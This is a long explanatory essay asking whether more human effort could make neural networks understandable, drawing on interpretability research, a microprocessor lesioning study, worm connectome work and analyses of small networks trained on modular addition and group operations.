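# Can More Human Effort Make Neural Networks Understandable?

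## The question, the argument and the terms

A neural network is a computer system that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Chatbots and image classifiers are neural networks. Their developers can read every number in a network but generally cannot say what it will do with an input nobody has tried. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and wants more research on it.

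Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. The field is small. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that as of early 2025 it had about 0.1 percent as many people and 0.01 percent as much money as the work of making AI more capable. Perhaps the field just needs more people. Or it may lack something else, in which case new researchers would mostly get stuck where the earlier ones did.

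### How a trained network differs from written software

Programmers plan ordinary software, write source code that carries out the plan, and compile it into binary instructions. Anyone who wants to know what the program does can read the source, where the variables have names and a person chose the order of the steps. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who did much to start the field, points out that a neural network has no such source code. Its developers choose an objective, and training produces the network's parameters directly from it.

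A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers begin with random numbers and give the model a snippet to continue. A separate algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. No one decides what a particular number is for. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told a podcast from the technical publisher O'Reilly that such models are "almost grown".

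Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained numbers and produced many more when it ran. Its engineers could have said what each number meant, and that it meant nothing else, and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. A biochemist who suspects that a protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease knows much less about that protein than the engineers knew about Deep Blue's numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that interpretability has not reached a thousandth of the Deep Blue standard, though they note that they did not calculate the figure.

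They favour spending much more on interpretability but doubt that it would be enough. About a decade ago they told a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could work out how, and they would still give that advice. They reasoned that established researchers would move into the area if someone paid them, and that a funder could tell good work from bad more easily than in their own line of research. Yet they guess that the field has come only between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to helping with AI's major problems. The top of that range is a hundred times the bottom, and neither end is based on a measurement, so it is best read as the judgment of two prominent pessimists.

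The comparison with Deep Blue is limited because nobody has ever written by hand a program that converses the way a language model does. Developers therefore have no transparent equivalent to use instead.

### Weights, activations and the units in between

The weights of a network are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is the value that a part of the network takes while it processes a particular input, and activations change with every input. A neuron is a single computing unit that outputs one activation. In the simplest design the computation is

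$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the numbers coming in from earlier in the network, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $b$ are weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A patient person could do any step of this with a pencil. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Someone who reverse-engineers software has to work out which stretches of memory hold one variable and what that variable stands for. The interpretability researcher has almost the same job.

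Researchers would like to find features in that memory. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, in one neuron or in a pattern across many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a convenient case in which a neuron's activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. An analyst could easily label such a neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

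The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. Take two neurons, A and B, and three features. "Dog" activates A, "red" activates B, and "praise" activates both. This works as long as dogs and redness seldom appear together, because together they would activate the same neurons as praise. It also makes A polysemantic, meaning that an analyst who studies A alone will find that it responds to both dogs and praise and has no single meaning. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

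If features are patterns spread over neurons, someone has to recover the patterns. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, describe how it works. An encoder takes the list of activations $h$ at one place in the network and turns it into a much longer list of strengths $\alpha_i$, and training pushes nearly all of those strengths to zero on any given input. A decoder then rebuilds the original from the few that remain:

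$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a dictionary entry, a fixed pattern across neurons, and researchers hope that each entry matches one feature of the network. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported a dictionary of 16 million entries for one model.

The formula is only approximate, and the gap matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the rebuilt ones, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This is a shortfall in coverage, the share of a network, or of a behaviour, that an explanation accounts for. A dictionary can contain millions of sensible-looking entries and still leave out much of what the network uses.

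A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The parts may be neurons, features or larger components, and the connections show which part passes information to which. Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means switching it off or replacing it and seeing how the output changes.

A demonstration in December 2024 combined several of these pieces. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained a second AI system to summarize the results in English. The researchers asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11, a mistake many models made at the time. Some of the neurons most active on the word "bigger" had summaries that mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible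 verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who watched, says he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. He also notes that knowing something about millions of activations is different from knowing everything about one, and that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

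Ablation does not always give such a clear result. Quanta Magazine describes networks with many independent clusters of components that do the same thing, and cases of "emergent self-repair", in which other components take over the function of the part that researchers switched off. A part can therefore look unnecessary when ablated even though the network normally relies on it.

### The argument against more manpower

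The case for thinking that labour is the wrong remedy runs as follows.

1. Developers already have all the data about a network: every weight, and every activation on any input they care to run.
2. Reading those data does not yield predictions about what the network will do on new inputs.
3. More readers using the same methods will repeat the same failure.
4. So labour is not the only thing missing.

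Premise 1 is close to a plain fact, at least for developers, who have access that outsiders often lack. Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights, together with its architecture (the plan of which parts connect to which), "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions". Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain.

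Premise 2 should be read as saying that the numbers don't give us advance knowledge of how a network will behave on a whole class of inputs. Anyone with a computer can find out what the network does with one new input by running it, but no workforce could test every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of only twenty pieces. Olah calls this the curse of dimensionality and observes that it affects ordinary software just as badly. Reverse engineers cope because code describes a program's behaviour over all its inputs without listing them. The weights are also a finite description, so although the curse rules out exhaustive testing, people might still be able to understand the network by studying its mechanism.

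Researchers have so far mostly failed to make neural networks understandable. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the level of description. Quantum fields explain, in a sense, everything a car's differential does, but a lecture on them wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. Weights and activations explain a language model in the same unhelpful sense. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI systems. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded that it was.

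Premise 2 has exceptions at small scale, and they may be growing. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, describes a paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which leading models, especially GPT-6 Astra, interpreted and modified the raw weights of a machine learning model given to them as text. He then got a much smaller model on his own laptop to handle one of the paper's examples. A network whose weights fit in a prompt must be tiny compared with a chatbot, so premise 2 still holds for the systems people worry about, though it isn't guaranteed to always hold.

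The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to doubt. Suppose one analyst fails to explain a network in a year. If the analyst ran out of time, ten analysts will get further, and the premise is false. If the analyst finished and the labels did not add up to a prediction, ten analysts will only reach the same result sooner. At least one reason to suspect the second diagnosis is that the field has no settled account of its basic unit, the feature. Olah admits that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If a feature is any property that a person could name, the definition leaves out properties that networks use and people lack words for. If it is any function of the input, then "car or cat" counts as a feature just as much as "car" does. More staff would not resolve this confusion merely by labelling faster. Sharkey and colleagues rank it among the field's most significant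 open questions, though they add that confused concepts can still be useful.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It leaves room for labour to be one of several missing things.

### What "unlimited manpower" could mean

The phrase can mean at least three things. The most literal is more analyst hours, meaning time people spend applying existing methods to a given network. Premise 3 is an objection to this kind of effort. The second is more method research, meaning time people spend inventing better ways to analyse networks or to build ones that are easier to analyse. Premise 3 is no objection to this, because it concerns readers who keep the same methods. Sharkey and colleagues hold that the field needs both wider use of its current methods and better ones.

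The remaining possibility is an idealised reader with unlimited time and patience. Such a reader could run the network on every prompt up to some length and write down the answers. That would settle any question about what the network does on those prompts, though the list might be too long for any human to use. With $10^{94}$ prompts, it does not follow that a very large team could do the same, although people sometimes make that inference.

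Automated interpretability uses AI systems to cheaply do the labelling, testing or investigating that human analysts would otherwise do. Barez and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect features and circuits by hand at current model sizes, and consider some automation already necessary. Automation only adds more of the same kind of work, unless the AI systems also start to improve the methods.

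The amount of labour needed depends on the goal, and people often confuse four goals. The least demanding is to label the parts by saying what tends to activate each neuron or feature. The second, which is harder, is to explain one behaviour by showing which parts produce it and checking the account by ablation, as Transluce did with 9.9 and 9.11. The third, harder still, is to predict what the network will do on inputs unlike those the analyst has studied. The most demanding is to rule a behaviour out, for instance by establishing that no input will make the model help with a certain crime. Barez and colleagues point out that tests of a model's outputs can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

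How much of the network has been explained matters more with each step. Labelling half the neurons completes half of the labelling task, and someone explaining one behaviour can ignore every part that plays no role in it. Ruling a behaviour out requires explaining the whole network, because any unexplained part may be what produces the behaviour. It is therefore useful to check which goal a claim of "understanding" refers to. Sharkey and colleagues define the word as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. The first part of this definition is very demanding, but a single successful edit to a network would satisfy the second.

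### What the labour would cost

A rough calculation shows how far apart these goals lie. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which offers machine-written explanations for all the neurons of the older language model GPT-2, counts 307,200 of them. Suppose a human analyst needs ten minutes to label one neuron and works 2,000 hours a year. Labelling them all takes

$$307{,}200 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 51{,}200 \text{ hours} \approx 26 \text{ person-years}$$

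A company could staff that without much trouble.

But neurons act together. One may matter only when another is active, or may compensate for another that a researcher has switched off, so an analyst who examines them one at a time will miss part of what they do. With $n = 307{,}200$ neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 47.2 billion. At ten minutes a pair, examining them all would take about 7.9 billion hours, or roughly 3.9 million person-years. Examining every triple would take roughly 100,000 times as long.

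Nobody would really work this way, and the second figure assumes the worst case, in which any neuron might interact with any other. Modular structure would cut it drastically. If the network fell into 1,000 modules of about 307 neurons each, and individual neurons interacted only within their own module, an analyst would have to check about 47 million pairs of neurons and another half a million pairs of modules. That would take around 4,000 person-years, a thousandth of the original estimate. Olah agrees that modularity helps but doubts that it is what makes understanding possible. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but he calls one whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings "terrifying". The same worry applies to the lower estimate of 26 person-years, because the 307,200 units it covers may be the wrong ones to label.

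The ten minutes are a guess, and how the total grows with the size of the network matters more than the total itself. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, argued in a critique that the AI safety community's work on mechanistic interpretability should focus on automating the generation of hypotheses about how networks work. A forum commenter thought full automation was slightly too high a bar, given how useful human thought is, and proposed instead that the human labour required should grow more slowly than any polynomial in the size of the network. For instance, it might stay constant or grow with the logarithm of the size.

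The criterion is strict because no method that requires a person to look at each part can pass it, however fast the person works. In a network a thousand times larger than GPT-2, labelling, which grows in proportion to size, would rise from 26 person-years to about 26,000, and checking every pair would rise from 3.9 million person-years to 3.9 trillion. Labour that grew with the logarithm of size would rise by about 55 percent. Hiring could keep up with logarithmic growth indefinitely and with proportional growth for a while.

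We can't tell from this kind of arithmetic whether the finished labels would let anyone predict anything. To find out, we have to look at cases where labour, data or machine help was plentiful, and ask how much labour went into each, what people could newly predict afterwards, and what stopped them from getting further.

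## A microprocessor and a worm: complete data without understanding

Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and that bigger recordings and better algorithms would show how brains process information. Nobody can check this on a brain, because no complete recording of one exists and nobody knows what the correct explanation would look like. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested it on a machine that engineers already understand. They analysed the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as though it were the brain of an unfamiliar animal.

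### A chip with nothing hidden

The Visual6502 team had already stripped the packaging from several of these chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits, partly with software and partly by hand. This produced a list of 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and their connections, accurate enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for three behaviours of the animal. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and they could break any part.

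They also knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers, and then fetches the next one. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. Some of the types were real groups, such as transistors that hold a stored value. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, and a list of types does not explain how the chip executes an instruction.

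Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, which neuroscientists call lesioning and interpretability researchers call ablation. They forced each one permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the change made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) It would be a mistake to call any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they help to perform simple operations, such as addition, that any program may need. The list would probably look different with other games. More staff would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording had already lesioned every transistor. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

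A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against some property of the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct connection with how bright the pixel will be. The tuning probably arose because stages of the game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is doing. Labels for neurons in language models are often based on the same sort of evidence.

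Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed almost no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them would switch together. Researchers have found the same pattern in real neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip's transistors also produce this pattern, though their interactions are very simple, so researchers can infer little about the mechanism from it.

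Other analyses averaged activity over whole regions of the chip. The averages contained rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then applied Granger causality, which tests whether adding one region's past activity improves a prediction based on another region's own past. The test correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

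The last method used all the transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction rewrites a large recording in terms of a few underlying patterns, here by finding two smaller tables of non-negative numbers whose product approximates the original:

$$X \approx WH$$

$X$ holds the activity of each transistor at each moment, $W$ records how much each transistor takes part in each pattern, and $H$ records how strong each pattern is over time. The method is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it uses six patterns instead of millions. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because it gave the most readable result. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found that two patterns tracked the chip's clock and another tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. The method therefore found real variables, but the researchers recognised them only because they already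 had the list of 25 signals. Learning that a chip has a clock also reveals little about what the chip computes.

The experiment was narrower than the phrase "complete data" suggests. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover little beyond the start-up of three programs and miss much of what the chip can do. Two researchers also applied each method only once, which is not much labour. Still, I doubt that a hundred more people running the same analyses would have identified an adder. The methods' failure worries me less than how closely their output resembled published findings about brains. Someone who didn't already know the chip's design could not have told from these results how little they explained.

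### A worm with most of the labels missing

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Its wiring diagram, or connectome, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the computer available then had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so the team traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They combined sections from five animals and counted roughly 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron signals to another with a chemical), 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) and 2,000 connections to muscles. Labour and automation do solve the problem of mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the worm and costs around $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

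The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strong a connection is, how its effect unfolds over time, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) cites two neuroscientists who hold that the wiring alone would not reveal the dynamics of even two neurons. According to the review *Connectomes*, modellers infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the predicted chemical at each synapse, and its strength from the number of synapses. Errors in either inference carry over into the simulation.

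Many signals also bypass the wiring. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on neurons with no synapse between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict. In a 2026 study described in an MIT release on SoylentNews, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and others followed ten neurons as worms smelled an odour, reversed, turned and moved forward again, and worked out which neuron did what. Removing a chemical called tyramine from one neuron largely disrupted both the behaviour and the sequence of activity.

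Simulation has therefore moved slowly. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, has produced a virtual worm with basic locomotion, but Zanichelli and colleagues list finding food by smell, responding to temperature and learning among its future goals. OpenWorm (2026) still describes a complete 959-cell organism as a plan. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl. Another group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but did not model the senses or behaviour.

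Even a lifelike simulation can mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill et al. (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. The trained network could make up for a brain that had nothing to do with the body, so realistic walking was no evidence that the brain model was right.

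The wiring diagram still has some use. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites work in which highly connected "hub" neurons in the diagram were strongly associated with correlations across the whole brain. Manpower is also limited. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind, so more people using existing tools might well help. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that current datasets are too small and come from different animals, and that researchers could now stimulate and record throughout the worm's nervous system to fill the gaps.

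### What a network gives its analyst

A neural network has none of the worm's gaps.

| | Worm | Simulated chip | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Known | Known | Known |
| Strength and sign of connections | Mostly unknown | Transistor behaviour known | Known exactly |
| Signals outside the wiring | Many | None | None |
| Recording | About half the neurons at once | Everything | Everything |
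| Interventions | Possible, but laborious | Any | Any |
| Known design to check against | No | Yes | No |

Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. An analyst can also rerun the same input as often as necessary, change one number and see what happens. This removes the main problem in studying the worm, which is missing data. It also removes part of the problem in studying the chip, because researchers can write inputs that call for one kind of computation, which Jonas and Kording could not easily do with three video games.

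Haspel and colleagues, including Kording, want to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs and combine the results into a simulation. They note that some neuroscientists count being able to simulate a system as understanding it. By that standard, developers understand every network they train, since running the network simulates it perfectly. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) rules this out by requiring a faithful summary much shorter than the system itself. Such a summary is closer to what people want from interpretability, and more complete data does not provide it.

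A summary needs the right units, and a network's analyst is in much the same position as Jonas and Kording were with the chip. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are not the only way to decompose a model's activity. Two analysts with identical, complete data could therefore produce different lists of parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". On the last row of the table, networks are worse off than the chip, because there is no engineer's diagram an analyst could use to check a list of parts.

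### Would engineers have done better?

The chip experiment was arguably unfair. People designed the 6502, and its parts have clean functions, but the analysts used generic methods that made no use of this. An electrical engineer with the same list of connections would look for registers, a decoder and adders, and would probably find them. Jonas and Kording largely accept this point. They describe their study as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods and say better theories are the most obvious thing that could have helped, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

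I think the objection is right about the chip, and it changes what the experiment shows.

The data were sufficient all along, but researchers lacked a good guess about what to look for. This is a reason to research better methods rather than spend more analyst hours on the same ones.

It is less clear that researchers can make good guesses about neural networks. Engineers recognise an adder because other engineers invented it, whereas training may produce computations that no person has thought of. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) concedes that most models trained on complex tasks will offer no obvious algorithm to test. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if the brain is simple, people may eventually guess how it works and confirm the guess, but if it isn't, guessing may never converge. Researchers also risk finding only what they expect. *Testing the Tools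 of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that methods developed on hand-picked, easily understood examples may detect only simple mechanisms, although a network could implement a vast range of algorithms.

*Multilevel Interpretability* nevertheless recommends starting small, with tasks researchers already know a solution to, and using what they learn to guide the search in larger models.

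## Small networks that have been analysed almost completely

Researchers have followed that advice most thoroughly with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to do these sums and worked out how it does them. Going by the dimensions they give, the network has about 227,000 weights. It has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, but a list of the answers would not explain how the network arrives at them.

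This network and a few like it have probably been analysed more per weight than any others, so they are the closest thing to a test of what enormous effort would achieve on a large network.

### Addition on a circle

The network's input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. An attention layer moves information between these positions, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the output weights give each of the 113 candidate answers a score. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer. Nanda and colleagues found that the network calculates the scores as follows.

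1. It turns each input number into a point on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the pair $\cos(wa), \sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 moves. The network uses five frequencies in parallel: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
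$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives the point for $a+b$. The network does not have to subtract 113, because adding 113 leads back to the same point. For each candidate $c$, the output weights calculate $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 if $c$ is right and is smaller otherwise. The network adds these values over the five frequencies.

A single frequency would leave near-ties. Take 50 + 80 again and compare the right answer, 17, with a wrong one, 25. At frequency 14 each step of 1 moves 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, and 25 lands almost exactly on top of 17. The other frequencies separate them:

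| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5.000 | 1.395 |

(The trained network gives the frequencies somewhat unequal weight, which the table ignores.)

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Five cosine terms explained 95 percent of the variance in all 1.44 million scores, 113 for each possible input. When they replaced the network's scores with the five-term formula, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on sums the network had not trained on fell to a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70 percent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing them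 with that formula raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not change the accuracy. This is much better coverage than anyone has reported for a language model, although the other 79 neurons lack such a simple description.

Nanda and colleagues also used their explanation to study how the network learned. Networks like this one "grok", meaning that they memorise the training examples early on and then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, abruptly start getting unseen sums right. Knowing which frequencies mattered, the researchers could measure how far the circuit had developed at each point in training. Most of it formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when a jump would happen.

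They report that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", but Neel Nanda did most of the reverse engineering himself, so one skilled person can evidently get very far with a network of this size. It helped a great deal that mathematicians had already worked out the trigonometry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) suggests that exact circuit analysis will be harder for other modular operations, not all of which have an analytical algorithm to look for. Even for addition, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes a full understanding as still challenging, particularly in theory.

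### A second algorithm for the same sums

A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda's team had found and "pizza" for the new one.

For example, to add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour dial, the clock algorithm adds their angles, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, or 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint of the straight line between 10 and 3. Seen from the centre, this midpoint is in the direction of 15°, halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is in the same direction, and the midpoint of 4 and 9 is in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 1 on the dial, and their midpoints fall on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs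 to work out which line is closest to the midpoint, or which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in.

The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, where all the lines meet. This weakness appears in the formulas for the scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

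The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on $a-b$. It did in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant, and mostly did not in a standard one. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each input. Only the pizza algorithm should respond to both inputs in the same way. The responses were 99 percent similar in the network with fixed attention and 33 percent similar in the standard network.

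With one circle isolated at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75 percent. The clock formula was the wrong explanation, but someone who knew only that formula could easily have taken 75 percent as a good start on the right one.

The clock algorithm requires multiplying inputs, which attention does well. The pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention up from constant to normal, the networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two.

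These results don't refute the original analysis, since the standard network did use the clock, but they show that explaining one network may not explain similar ones. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, across the whole range of attention settings, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles. For networks of two, three and four layers, the figures were 10, 12 and 6 percent. The rest used lines or stranger curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work to analyse in detail.

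If a researcher had to analyse every network by hand, as Nanda did, the hours of work would grow with the number of networks people train. The tests that distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm reduce this work, because a program can apply them to thousands of networks. But a program can only sort networks into categories that someone has already thought of, so a person had to come up with the pizza algorithm before a program could test for it.

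### Three accounts of one kind of network

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks, each based on a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called $S_5$, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. A network that learns this rule has 14,400 possible inputs, about as many as the addition network.

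Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, wanted to know whether networks with similar tasks learn similar circuits. Mathematicians can represent each reordering by a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by a quantity that is largest when $c$ is correct:

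$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the representation, $c^{-1}$ is the reordering that undoes $c$, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The method for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores, and ablating the remainder did not change the loss. The representations a network learned depended on its random starting point.

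In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that the inputs to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A coset here is a set of related reorderings, such as all those that move object 1 to position 5. On their account, a neuron fires when the combined reordering certainly does not put a particular object in a particular place. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in one trivial case, and judged that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

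They tested it by intervening in 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100 percent, as they had predicted, and reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the neurons' usual function with an absolute value even lowered the loss, which they had no reason to expect from the matrix account. They described the network as completely reverse-engineered, but also called it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even in a setting this simple.

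In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. In their account, the network stores a small set of directions, and each reordering only rearranges the directions within that set. The most common representation of $S_5$ has five directions, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of directions, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This explained why networks learn this representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which the first paper had not. The other representation needs at least ten directions and therefore at least 100 neurons.

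Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The experiments that had persuaded Stander's team were therefore weak support for the account, though a failed prediction would have counted heavily against it. Running the same interventions on another thousand networks would not have helped much, because the field needed a test that a merely plausible explanation could fail.

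### Shorter proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had proposed one a few months before in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask for a proof that a particular network gets at least a certain share of its inputs right. Running the network on every input proves the exact figure, but this is the longest proof. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. An explanation counts as understanding if it helps to prove a high figure in far fewer steps than trying every input.

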